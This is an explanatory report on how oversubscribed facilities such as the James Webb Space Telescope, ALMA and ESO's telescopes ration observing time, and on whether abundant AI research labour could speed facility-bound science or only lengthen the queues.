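# Oversubscribed Scientific Facilities as a Limit on Research Output

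## How shared facilities ration time, and the argument about AI researchers

A user facility is a large scientific instrument, or a group of instruments, that an organisation runs for outside researchers, who apply for time on it. Telescopes are the most familiar kind. Others include particle colliders, cryo-electron microscopes (which image frozen protein molecules) and centres that sequence DNA in bulk. Synchrotrons are also user facilities. They are rings in which fast electrons give off X-rays for dozens of experimental stations, called beamlines, at once. Hardly any university could pay for one of the big machines alone. De Becker (2026), in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, puts the cost of the twin Keck telescopes in Hawaii at about $405 million in 2019 prices, and the yearly cost of running a telescope at several percent of its capital cost.

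Because such machines are few, researchers usually request more hours than exist. Artificial intelligence could multiply the requests and also change how much scientists learn from each hour. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites an internal OpenAI count that, by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. An agent's workday may not match a scientist's, so a better unit is the AI researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that does as much research labour as one human researcher. If these equivalents came to outnumber human scientists many times over, telescopes and X-ray sources would still have the same number of hours. Some argue that science would speed up anyway, because better questions and better analysis would draw more from every hour. Others argue that the extra requests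 would only lengthen the queues.

### How a facility chooses

Once or twice a year, the observatories that run most world-class telescopes issue a call for proposals, which invites scientists to apply for time in a coming period. Each team submits a few pages describing its scientific question, its targets and the hours it needs. A time allocation committee, typically four to ten scientists, then ranks the proposals and recommends who gets time. Some committees mark every proposal themselves, while others gather reports from outside reviewers. Observatory staff usually check separately whether the instrument can do what the team wants.

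At the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs the Very Large Telescope in Chile, schedulers start with the highest-ranked proposal and work down the list until the time runs out, according to *End-to-end science operations in the era of extremely large telescopes* (2022). They also accept some lower-priority programmes beyond that point, to run when weather or timing rules out higher-ranked ones. A few hours are allocated outside this ranking, because observatory directors keep a small reserve for urgent or novel requests and teams that build an instrument often receive guaranteed nights on it.

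The oversubscription factor measures competition for time as the hours requested in one call divided by the hours available. The acceptance rate measures it as the share of submitted proposals that win time. If every team requested the same number of hours and each successful team received its full request, the acceptance rate would be the inverse of the factor. *The 3.6 meter Devasthal Optical Telescope* (2019) reports figures close to this for an Indian telescope. Over three calls, the factor was about 3, and 41 of 120 proposals, or 34%, won time.

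However, the same oversubscription factor can go with very different acceptance rates. If a call offers 100 hours and receives twenty requests for 5 hours each and two for 100 hours each, the factor is 3. The committee could accept twenty of the twenty-two proposals if it prefers the short projects, but only one if it prefers a long project.

De Becker collects oversubscription factors for well-known telescopes from various sources. The ranges reflect different calls for proposals, and some are old. The figure for the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, comes from a report published in 2000.

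| Telescope | Where it observes | Oversubscription factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble | Space, mainly visible and ultraviolet | 6–12 |
| XMM-Newton | Space, X-ray | 6–9.5 |
| Chandra | Space, X-ray | 4–6 |
| Keck | Ground, visible and infrared | about 5 |
| Subaru | Ground, visible and infrared | 3–5 |
| Very Large Telescope | Ground, visible and infrared | 2–5 |
| Gemini | Ground, visible and infrared | 1.5–3.5 |
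| Very Large Array | Ground, radio | 2–3.5 |

Space telescopes have the highest oversubscription factors, including the James Webb Space Telescope, at 4.1 to 9 in its earlier calls. No telescope in the collection has a factor below 1.

These numbers do not directly measure how short science is of telescope time, partly because observatories benefit from a high oversubscription factor. De Becker notes that they can cite heavy demand when asking for money for operations, upgrades or new instruments. Stiff competition also reassures funders that expensive hours go to selected projects.

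The factor also changes when the supply of hours changes. In the second half of 2009, Australia's factor for the Gemini North telescope, including some exchange time on other telescopes, reached a record 4.53 (Anglo-Australian Observatory 2009). Proposals had risen by about 50%, while the hours open to Australian applicants on Gemini had fallen by 40% to correct an imbalance among the partner countries. If requested hours grew in step with proposals, the cut raised the factor more (multiplying it by 1.67) than the new demand did (1.5). Three years later, the factor for Gemini North fell from 3.2 to 2.5 as total demand grew by 15% on the previous half-year and the available time grew by 35% (AAO 2012).

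The oversubscription factor can overstate or understate unmet demand, and nobody can tell which from the factor alone. A team that is rejected three times and applies again adds its hours to four successive calls, although it wants the data only once, while a team that doesn't apply because it expects to fail adds nothing.

It also doesn't measure the quality of the rejected work. De Becker, an experienced astronomer, estimates from impression rather than measurement that 80 to 90% of proposals in a typical call are good or very good, with a few percent weak and a few percent excellent. If this is right, many rejected proposals are nearly as good as the accepted ones, and additional hours would go to them. More proposals of similar quality would help much less, because committees already receive more good proposals than they can approve.

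### Rationing and queueing

A periodic call for telescope proposals is a form of rationing, although people often speak of it as a queue. Once the committee has filled the period, the rejected proposals lapse and have no place in the next call. A team that still wants the data must revise its proposal and submit it again, against new competitors and perhaps before a partly new panel, and even a revision that answers every criticism may fail.

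Extra applicants therefore lower the acceptance rate and increase the effort that scientists spend on unsuccessful proposals. They also delay research indirectly, because more teams have to apply repeatedly. If a team had the same independent chance in every call, it would need an average of five attempts at an acceptance rate of 20% and ten at 10%. With one call a year, ten attempts would take a decade. In practice, chances vary widely between teams, some teams improve their chances by revising their proposals, and others give up.

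A true queue forms under rolling access, where a facility takes requests at any time and works through them in order. Here the textbook model is simple. Jobs arrive at random at an average rate λ, a single server handles them one at a time, and the time each job takes also varies at random, so that the server can complete μ jobs a week on average. (Formally, the arrivals follow a Poisson process and the service times an exponential distribution.) The average time that a job spends in the system, from arrival to completion, is

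W = 1 / (μ − λ).

If a facility can complete 10 jobs a week and 9 arrive each week, the average job spends 1 week in the system. With 9.9 arrivals, a tenth more work, it spends 10 weeks. At 10 or more arrivals, the average time has no stable value. With 11, the facility still completes only 10 jobs a week, so the backlog grows by about one job a week for as long as arrivals continue at that rate.

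In a first-come, first-served queue, extra requests raise output until the machine is always busy, and after that they only add delay. But when a committee ranks proposals, it can fill the same hours with better projects as more teams apply, provided it can recognise the better ones.

### Four premises

The claim that more AI researchers would *only* lengthen the queues is stronger than it may look. It needs all of the following:

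1. Capacity stays fixed over the period in question.
2. Results need new facility time in fixed proportion, so that twice the results take twice the hours.
3. Extra research labour cannot raise the value of an hour, whether through a better choice of projects, better experimental design, better analysis or the use of archives.
4. AI does not speed up the funding and building of facilities.

Whether capacity stays fixed depends mostly on the length of the period. A telescope's capacity is nearly fixed over one year because the number of clear nights is limited. Over twenty years, capacity probably changes even without AI, since governments build new facilities and engineers fit faster detectors to old ones. AI might change the lead time, the years from a formal proposal for a facility to its first use by researchers. Software can perhaps shorten the design work, but it is much less clear that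 it can shorten a parliament's budget cycle or the polishing of a mirror.

The assumption that results rise in fixed proportion to new hours is clearly weak for archival research, which uses data that a facility has already collected and made available. Most astronomical archives are open to everyone, though the team that requested an observation usually has exclusive use of the data for the first year. Committees reject proposals to collect data the archive already holds unless the team explains why it needs more. An AI system searching old observations would need no new telescope time, but it could find only what earlier observers had happened to record.

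DeBardeleben says that validated simulation raises the value of the remaining facility time, and illustrates this with a hypothetical case. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment. Simulations cut the list to forty. The programme picks six for synthesis, and only two fit the schedule of the instrument that has to test them. The instrument had room for two samples before the agents arrived, so the number of measurements has not changed. But two samples picked from ten thousand candidates are probably more promising than two picked from the fifty that a human group might have thought of. The gain depends on how far people can trust the simulation, and that trust has to come from earlier measurements.

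One false premise is enough to disprove the "only" in the pessimists' claim, but their worry may still be justified. If research labour grew tenfold and better analysis got 5% more out of each hour of facility time, they would be wrong on a technicality. The size of the effect therefore matters more than whether it exists.

### How far labour can stand in for facility time

Economists have a standard way to put this question. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input, here research labour, can replace another, here facility time. Zero means not at all. With equal weights on the two inputs, the usual formula for output is

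Y = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ F^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where L is research labour and F is facility time. Set both to 1 at the start, so that output is 1 as well. Now let AI multiply research labour by ten while facility time stays where it was.

At an elasticity of zero, output equals the smaller of the two inputs, so it stays at 1 despite the extra researchers. At 0.5, the exponents become −1 and Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Adding more labour shrinks the first term in the denominator towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(LF). Output is then √10, or about 3.16, and grows without limit as labour increases.

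| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no ceiling |

These are illustrations, not estimates. The equal weights are arbitrary and affect the result. If facility time has a weight of 20% instead of 50%, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 5. The true elasticity surely differs between fields, and may differ within one field between a survey of the whole sky and a search for a single rare particle decay.

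In the same example, growth in research labour also raises the value of a second telescope. With the elasticity still at 0.5, doubling facility time before the growth in labour raises output from 1 to 1.33, a gain of a third. After the growth, the same doubling raises output from 1.82 to 3.33, a gain of 83%. When facility time is the bottleneck, abundant research labour makes each additional hour more valuable, which strengthens the case for paying for more hours.

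### Weak links, and ways around them

The most careful statement of the pessimistic side comes from growth economics, in work that has little to do with telescopes. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential yet hard to improve. They model the production of new ideas as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so every task is a "weak link" and the scarcest input limits the whole. A single increase in the share of automated research tasks then raises the level of ideas but, in their central case, leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Steady automation does more for growth, because human researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining tasks.

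That model treats human researchers as scarce and capital as plentiful. For oversubscribed facilities, these assumptions have to be reversed, and Aghion and colleagues' discussion of bottlenecks that would survive even complete automation is useful here. If a superintelligence became infinitely productive at some share of tasks, output would depend on the rest, and growth might be slow if nobody could improve those by much. They contrast computing speed, which has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. Yet they also list running experiments and sequencing genomes among the research tasks that technology has already improved. One has to study an instrument's history, rather than rely on the model, to determine whether it behaves more like a computer or a power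 plant.

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to quantify weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They base this on published estimates for capital and labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7 and which they treat as an upper bound. They also note that the computer's share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing were a poor substitute for everything else. In their simulation, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least fifty years, but so slowly that the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links have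 gone.

The elasticity of 0.3 describes tasks across a national economy, so applying it to astronomers and telescope nights is a guess. If it did apply, the outlook for facility-bound science would be grim, as the table above shows.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives a simpler version of the argument. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The large gains arrive only after automation has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks. If AI also chose the hypotheses, the next bottleneck in many sciences would be measurement.

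DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, begins with the limits on facility time. "Inference may get cheaper while accelerators still have finite beam time," he writes, and he says much the same of telescope schedules. He accepts the objection that capable AI should also make it cheaper to select and check ideas, but replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Laboratories in which AI agents choose and run the next experiment can help where samples and procedures are standard, but he expects less from them in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations. His paper is an argument without data on facility output, and a national laboratory has an interest in the conclusion that facilities will matter more. For contrast, he points to a problem that needs no facility, the search for the largest possible networks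 under certain constraints. A public table of records for 126 cases of this problem logged 192 replacements, spread across 80 cases, in 2026 up to 7 October. The log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the burst of new records.

Optimists about AI generally accept that physical limits exist. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that each outperform Nobel laureates and work at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei then asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, since more intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. His list of limits includes the speed of the outside world and the need for data. He illustrates the need for data with a user facility, the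 particle accelerator. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

For particle physics, Amodei accepts most of the pessimist's case in the short run but disagrees about the building of new machines. He expects other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and expects it to find more ways around them over time by inventing experimental methods and building new tools. He is much bolder about biology, where he thinks more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have been made years earlier. The gene-editing method CRISPR, for instance, uses a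 bacterial system that biologists had known about for some 25 years. This is decent evidence that insight was scarce in those cases, but it applies poorly to a field in which everyone already knows which observation they want and cannot get enough facility time to make it.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes weak links. Among the optimists, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect very rapid progress once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI systems do not improve themselves. They think such an explosion is more likely than not this century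 and may well begin within a decade. Because the forecast concerns technology as a whole, software, mathematics and much of engineering could supply most of the progress while observational astronomy and particle physics, which depend on a handful of machines, continued at roughly their present pace.

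## Demand for the James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope is a $10 billion infrared observatory that began regular science operations in 2022. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore operates it for NASA and calls for proposals about once a year to fill a twelve-month period called a cycle. In the latest completed call, the oversubscription factor was between 12 and 13, higher than any factor in De Becker's collection.

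Webb's capacity is hard to increase. There is only one such telescope, and it is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far away for astronauts to visit and fit better instruments.

### How demand has grown

Astronomers wrote their Cycle 1 proposals before the launch, without knowing how well the telescope would work. According to STScI's *JWST Cycle 1 General Observer Submission Statistics* (2020), they submitted 1,173 proposals and requested about 24,500 hours. STScI had 6,000 hours to offer, so the cycle was oversubscribed by a factor of 4.1.

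Proposals for JWST time had risen to 1,931 by Cycle 3, almost 100 more than any observatory had received before, according to STScI's *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2023). STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) reports 2,377 proposals for Cycle 4, totaling about 78,000 hours, or about nine times the time available. STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025) reports 2,935 proposals for Cycle 5, which had an October 2025 deadline. The General Observer proposals among them, which are for new observations, totaled 101,751 hours.

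Between the first call for proposals and the fifth, the number of proposals grew 2.5-fold and the average hours requested per proposal grew by about two thirds, so total requested hours grew 4.2-fold. Available hours rose from 6,000 to 8,000, so the ratio of requested to available hours tripled.

Much of the recent growth came from new applicants. According to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*, the number of scientists leading a proposal rose by 17% between Cycles 4 and 5, while the number of proposals rose by 23%. Proposals per lead scientist therefore rose by only about 5%. AI writing tools may have helped both new and returning applicants, but these counts don't show how much of the growth is due to those tools and how much to the appeal of a telescope that works better than expected.

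### Cycle 5 in detail

STScI's official results, *JWST Cycle 5* (2026), report 2,942 submissions. Applicants withdrew 12, and STScI disqualified 75, mostly for breaking rules on anonymity, formatting or page limits. Of the 2,855 that went to reviewers, 2,568 were General Observer proposals, which requested 99,782 hours.

The removals explain why two oversubscription factors are reported for Cycle 5. Dividing the hours in the original submissions by 8,000 gives 12.7, which STScI rounded to 13. Using only the compliant proposals gives 12.5, which *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) rounds down to 12. Before rounding, the two factors differ by about 2%.

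STScI approved 225 General Observer proposals, or 8.8%, for 8,009 hours. The chances varied somewhat with the size of the request:

| Size of proposal | Hours requested | Approved | Hours approved | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | up to 20 | 105 | 1,116 | 10% |
| Small | over 20, up to 50 | 70 | 2,409 | 7% |
| Medium | over 50, up to 130 | 40 | 3,054 | 9% |
| Large | over 130 | 10 | 1,430 | 9% |

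At a success rate of 8.8%, a team with typical chances would need, on average, more than eleven yearly calls to win time. Still, 111 of the 240 scientists who led successful proposals had never led a Webb programme before.

STScI sends most proposals to panels of specialists, and each panel starts with a share of the hours proportional to the hours its proposals request. This rule matters for a future with many more applicants because a subject can increase its starting share by requesting more time. For example, two panels with equal requests would start with equal shares. If specialists in one subject used AI to double their requests, their panel would start with two thirds of the two panels' combined time, even if its proposals were no better. The other subject would have to produce more proposals to regain its share. Later steps in the selection may correct such a shift.

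### What more proposals could add

Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz say that reviewers liked many excellent proposals that STScI could not select. This fits De Becker's impression of telescope proposals in general. More observing hours would therefore be well used, but it is less clear that more proposals would improve the programme.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose the scientific quality of proposals follows a bell curve and STScI accepts the best fraction p. The average accepted proposal is then φ(z)/p standard deviations above the average submission, where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. If reviewers' scores have an imperfect correlation r with true quality, the advantage falls to r times that value.

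| Number of proposals | Acceptance rate | Advantage with perfect review | Advantage with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Cycle 5 | 8.8% | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| Twice as many | 4.4% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Ten times as many | 0.88% | 2.71 | 1.35 |

Under these assumptions, ten times the proposals would raise the average quality of what Webb observes by 0.9 standard deviations with perfect review, and by about half that with the weaker review. Quality would therefore improve without more observing time, contrary to the third premise. The scientific value of this improvement depends on how much better an excellent observation is than a very good one, which the model does not specify. It could be large if a few observations produce most of the important discoveries.

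Another assumption of the model is that the new proposals are as good, on average, as the old ones. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, in asking applicants to be thoughtful about generative AI, warn that submitting more proposals does not improve the odds as it would in a lottery. They mention that the scientists who led the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. They call this anecdotal, and it is weak evidence, because someone who submitted ten proposals, each with an average chance of acceptance, would still have a 40% probability of having none accepted.

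STScI requires applicants to declare their use of generative AI, and it does not accept invented references. In Cycle 5 it issued five warnings over AI use and disqualified nobody. These figures are a poor measure of how many applicants used such tools, because applicants who declared their use and checked their references broke no rule.

### What limits the hours

STScI offered 8,000 hours in Cycle 5, or 91% of the 8,760 hours in a year. Webb can observe almost all the time because it doesn't circle the Earth, which blocks most of Hubble's targets for half of each orbit. Few telescopes on the ground could approach that share. Even a telescope that never stopped observing could offer only 9.5% more hours.

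However, the 8,000 hours are charged time, which includes more than collecting light. STScI's *JWST Observing Overheads Summary* lists what else counts against a team's allocation: slewing, or turning, to each target, locking on to a guide star, making small movements during an observation, and preparing the instruments. Slews alone take a good deal of time because Webb is large and turns slowly.

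The number of hours in a call also depends on scheduling. For Cycle 6, STScI is offering up to 7,700 hours, 300 fewer than the year before. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* explains the reduction as a balance between scheduling efficiently and finishing programmes within their own cycle. A larger pool of approved programmes makes planners more likely to find one that fits a given gap, but it also means that fewer programmes finish in their cycle.

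Approved programmes, unlike rejected proposals, form a queue. Webb can see a given target only at certain times of year, so some observations have to wait. STScI's *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb* shows that the first plan for Cycle 4 ran about six months past the end of the cycle. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz expect observations left over from earlier cycles to use about 20% of the time between July 2026 and June 2027. Offering fewer new hours shortens this backlog and doesn't mean that Webb will observe less.

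If applicants requested as many hours for Cycle 6 as the compliant proposals did for Cycle 5, the smaller supply of observing hours alone would raise the oversubscription factor from 12.5 to 13.0. The Cycle 6 deadline was 30 September 2026, and STScI (2026) plans to announce the selections in March 2027. In its call for proposals, STScI said it expected the number of proposals to keep growing and warned that lead applicants might have to review proposals in the following cycle.

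Webb must also send its data to Earth through the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas that NASA shares among many spacecraft. Planners track each day's expected data volume as well as its observing time. STScI's *Artemis II's Possible Impact on JWST Science Operations* (2026) notes that human spaceflight takes priority when missions compete for the antennas. STScI's *Artemis II's April 1st Launch Impact on JWST Science Operations* (2026) describes a plan that assumed Webb would have about a quarter of its usual access during the ten days of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. The planners expected to make fewer observations and receive less data.

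According to *Artemis 1 moon mission squeezing communications with James Webb Space Telescope*, STScI adapted to the earlier Artemis 1 flight by moving shorter observations forward, because they produce less data and were less likely to fill the onboard storage. Ten days are under 3% of a year, so interruptions like these do not explain much of the shortage, but they show that the antennas could become the next limit if Webb's instruments produced much more data per hour.

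Funding is a less predictable limit. In June 2025, the teams that run Webb and Hubble were preparing to reduce operations because of funding shortfalls, according to Astronomy's *James Webb, Hubble space telescopes face reduction in operations over funding shortfalls* (2025). Live Science's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope faces potential 20% budget cut* traces part of the problem to the "idealistically low" estimates of running costs that the government used to save the project from cancellation in 2011. Webb's users committee, a group of astronomers that advises STScI, later made recommendations on the operations budget, the science budget and the Deep Space Network, according to STScI's *The Report from the 19th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026). A budget cut could limit the support available for planning observations, calibrating the instruments and helping users.

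One way around the limit is pure parallel observing, in which one instrument studies the main target while another records a neighbouring patch of sky. In Cycle 5, STScI approved one such programme, for 1,000 hours, out of 14 proposals that requested about 6,575 hours in total. This adds about 12% to the 8,009 hours that General Observers otherwise receive. The parallel team cannot choose where the telescope points, so the method suits surveys of distant galaxies but is nearly useless for studying a particular planet.

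### How much better scheduling could help

Webb's designers have already removed one source of lost time. Hubble's commands have fixed start times, so its planners have to assume the slowest plausible case. If a filter wheel might take a few seconds longer than usual to turn, they leave a gap for it, and these gaps add up over a mission. Webb instead starts each step when the previous one finishes, as *James Webb Telescope Issue* explains.

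Suppose overheads took a quarter of Webb's charged time and better software removed a fifth of them (both figures are invented for illustration). Out of 8,000 charged hours, the time spent collecting light would rise from 6,000 hours to about 6,300, a gain of 5%. That would be worth having on a $10 billion telescope, but with an oversubscription factor of 12.5, it would hardly change an applicant's chances.

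A 2026 trial in Chile gives some idea of what AI can do as a scheduler. Universe Today reports that Alex Drlica-Wagner of Fermilab and the University of Chicago and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan of Northwestern University trained a deep learning model on years of observations from the Dark Energy Survey, a large survey of galaxies. Given the telescope's current position, the model predicted where the astronomers had pointed it next and adjusted itself when it was wrong. After millions of repetitions, it had learned how moonlight and atmospheric conditions affect where the telescope should point, without having the astronomers' rules programmed into it.

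The team then used the model to schedule two real observing campaigns on the four-metre Blanco telescope. The model made a plan and revised it during the night as conditions changed. The team says the model performs about as well as a human scheduler, and they next aim to outperform one by trying strategies that no human would think of.

A model that only matches human performance adds no observing time, though it frees astronomers for other work and lets a telescope react faster when another observatory detects something short-lived. There is also no obvious reason that a model trained to imitate people would surpass them, so the team will probably need to train it for something else, such as the quality of the resulting data. Even then, much of the gain on Blanco would come from handling clouds and moonlight, which do not affect a telescope in space.

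### Research with data that already exist

Teams can also avoid competing for telescope time by using Webb's archive. Some observations are made public there with no period of exclusive access. In Cycle 5, these account for 2,275 hours, or 28% of the approved time. Any number of teams can download the same observation, so the wait for it would not grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

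Yet archival proposals fare little better than the rest. In Cycle 5, STScI approved 24 of 231, or about 10%:

| Type of archival proposal | Reviewed | Approved | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 107 | 13 | 12% |
| Theory | 104 | 8 | 8% |
| Legacy | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Archival proposals compete for grant money instead of telescope time. STScI can pay grants only to researchers in the United States, and the money supports people who analyse data or develop theory to interpret them. Anyone who already has a salary and a computer can use the public data without a proposal, so the proposals reflect only part of the archive's use. Their low acceptance rate is therefore a sign of scarce research funding, which cheap AI labour could ease, though it cannot ease the shortage of telescope time. The number of archival proposals rose from 139 in Cycle 3 to 243 in Cycle 5, somewhat faster than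 the number of General Observer proposals.

In some of the approved archival work, research labour can substitute for telescope time. One Legacy project aims to make all of Webb's high-contrast imaging more sensitive. Astronomers use these images to look for planets and other faint objects beside bright stars, but must first subtract the star's glare. The project models the optics in detail so that less glare remains after the subtraction.

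When random noise dominates, the clarity of a measurement (its signal-to-noise ratio) grows with the square root of the exposure time, so a measurement twice as clear takes four times as long. If better analysis made old images 10% clearer, the gain would match that from exposures 21% longer, since 1.1² = 1.21, and it would apply to every suitable image in the archive at once. Software can remove glare and instrument errors, but the gain is limited because it cannot recover light that the telescope never collected.

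The Space Telescope Science Institute treats a proposed observation as a duplicate if it has the same target, instrument, mode and optical elements as an earlier one and an exposure time within about a factor of four. A much longer exposure counts as new because it can reveal objects too faint for the earlier one to detect. Observations at a different wavelength or of a target that nobody has observed can also count as new.

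The archive also cannot make up for a missed observation when timing matters. Cycle 5 includes programmes to observe an impact on Jupiter or Saturn, a dangerous asteroid or the collision of two neutron stars, if the opportunity arises. Another programme will observe Neptune for 3.9 hours in each of five cycles to track the temperature of its upper atmosphere.

An image records everything in the field of view, including objects that did not interest the team that requested it. Most of Webb's spectroscopy, which splits light into its component wavelengths, covers only the objects a team selected. Spectroscopy accounts for 73% of the approved instrument time in Cycle 5, counting time on the second instruments that some teams run alongside the main one. Later researchers can reuse much of this data, but they are less likely to find an unstudied galaxy in it than in a wide image.

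STScI is considering much larger programmes, which could let it plan more of what goes into the archive. In October 2026 it asked astronomers for ideas that would each need more than about 300 hours (Cowing, 2026, *Call For White Papers On Multi-Cycle Treasury Concepts With JWST*). The telescope's users committee had already made recommendations on very large proposals after its May meeting (STScI, 2026, *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available*).

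If AI makes analysis abundant, the case for such programmes becomes stronger, because many more researchers could work on a large, uniform set of public data than on a few hours of observations of one star. STScI also invited astronomers to submit their concerns. The main one is likely to be that a single 600-hour programme would take as much time as 56 average Very Small programmes, in a call where nine out of ten Very Small proposals already fail.

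## How ALMA and ESO review a growing number of proposals

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) is a group of radio dishes in northern Chile that work together as one telescope. Astronomers use it to study cold gas and dust, such as in the discs where planets form. Partners in Europe, North America and East Asia run it in cooperation with Chile. The European partner is ESO, which also has its own telescopes in Chile, including the Very Large Telescope. Both observatories now make applicants review one another's proposals, so their records show how well selection can keep up as the number of proposals grows.

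Demand for ALMA's main array, which consists of 12-metre dishes, jumped in 2026. The figures come from ALMA's *Cycle 12 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2025) and ALMA's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026):

| | Cycle 12 (2025) | Cycle 13 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,640 | 1,839 | +12% |
| Hours requested on the main array | 30,062 | 37,474 | +25% |
| Hours offered on the main array | 4,300 | 4,300 | none |
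| Oversubscription factor | 7.0 | 8.7 | +25% |
| Average request per main-array proposal | 20.2 hours | 22.2 hours | +10% |

The last row excludes about 150 proposals per cycle that did not need the main array. A little over half of the growth in hours came from additional proposals, and the rest came from larger ones.

ESO announced the new total in *Record Number of Proposals Submitted for ALMA Cycle 13* (2026), but it is a record only if the 47 Large Programs, the biggest projects, are included. Without them, Cycle 13 had 1,792 proposals, slightly fewer than the 1,818 listed for 2018 in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026). Over the longer run, requests have grown much more in size than in number. The median time requested on the main array nearly tripled between 2016 and 2025, partly because ALMA began to encourage more ambitious projects, while the available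 hours rose only from about 3,000 to 4,300. ALMA therefore accepted about 420 proposals per cycle in the late 2010s but only about 250 per cycle since 2021.

ESO received fewer proposals per month of observing on its own telescopes for Period 117 than for either of the two periods before it. The total, 1,285 proposals in September 2025, was higher, but Period 117 lasts a year and earlier periods lasted about half as long. Compared with earlier periods, the number of proposals had risen by about 40% and requested time had roughly doubled, according to ESO (2025). ESO (2024) counted 763 proposals for the six months of Period 115, and ESO (2025) counted 913 for the seven months of Period 116. That makes 127 and 130 proposals per month, against 107 in Period 117.

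The lower monthly figure doesn't prove that demand fell, because a team that once wrote a proposal for each half-year can now put the whole project into one. The hours requested are a better measure of demand, and they suggest some real growth. Between Periods 116 and 117, hours requested per month of observing rose by 16% on one of the Very Large Telescope's four main telescopes and by 38% on another. ESO's *Paranal Observatory Statistics* warns readers to take the longer period into account. The first like-for-like comparison will be with Period 118, which also covers a year and had a proposal deadline of 22 September 2026 (ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 118* (2026)).

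Some of the pressure on ESO's telescopes comes from a shortage of available nights. ESO's *La Silla Paranal Period 117 Time Allocation* (2026) gives an "effective pressure" for each telescope, which is the competition ordinary projects face after ESO has set aside time for technical work, guaranteed observers and large programmes. It reached 11.5 on one telescope, mainly because surveys and the testing of a new instrument had taken so many nights. The average oversubscription factor for the whole period was only around 4.

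### How much of the growth comes from language models

Because a language model can draft a proposal in minutes, astronomers may submit ideas that they would once have thought not worth a week of writing. The most direct evidence is *Usage of Artificial Intelligence by ESO Telescope Users* (Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat, 2025), a survey with 827 respondents. Around 20–30% of them used language models when preparing proposals, and about 3% did when reviewing. Some may not have admitted this, since a few respondents wanted ESO to ban the tools or catch the people who use them.

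Use has probably risen since then. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched 207,111 papers for words that language models favour. They estimate that more than half of recent papers show signs of language-model use, although only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclose it. The study did not examine proposals, and astronomers who use a model to polish the English of a proposal may not submit more proposals.

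The timing is also evidence against language models as the main cause, at least until 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Excluding Large Programs, ALMA received 1,707 proposals in 2022, then 1,634, 1,654 and 1,595 in the next three years. The number jumped only in 2026. By then the models were far more capable, so they may have contributed, but the regional figures fit this explanation only partly. Requested hours rose by 31% in Europe, 28% in East Asia and 17% in North America, as one might expect if the tools helped people who write in a second language, but they fell by 9% in Chile.

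Grant applications are a useful analogy, though companies seeking money may behave differently from astronomers seeking data. In *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. By the end of 2024, around 40% of the abstracts contained text modified by a language model. Proposals that relied heavily on such text tended to score lower, but when the researchers followed the same proposals through repeated submissions, they found no sign that adopting a model had caused the lower scores.

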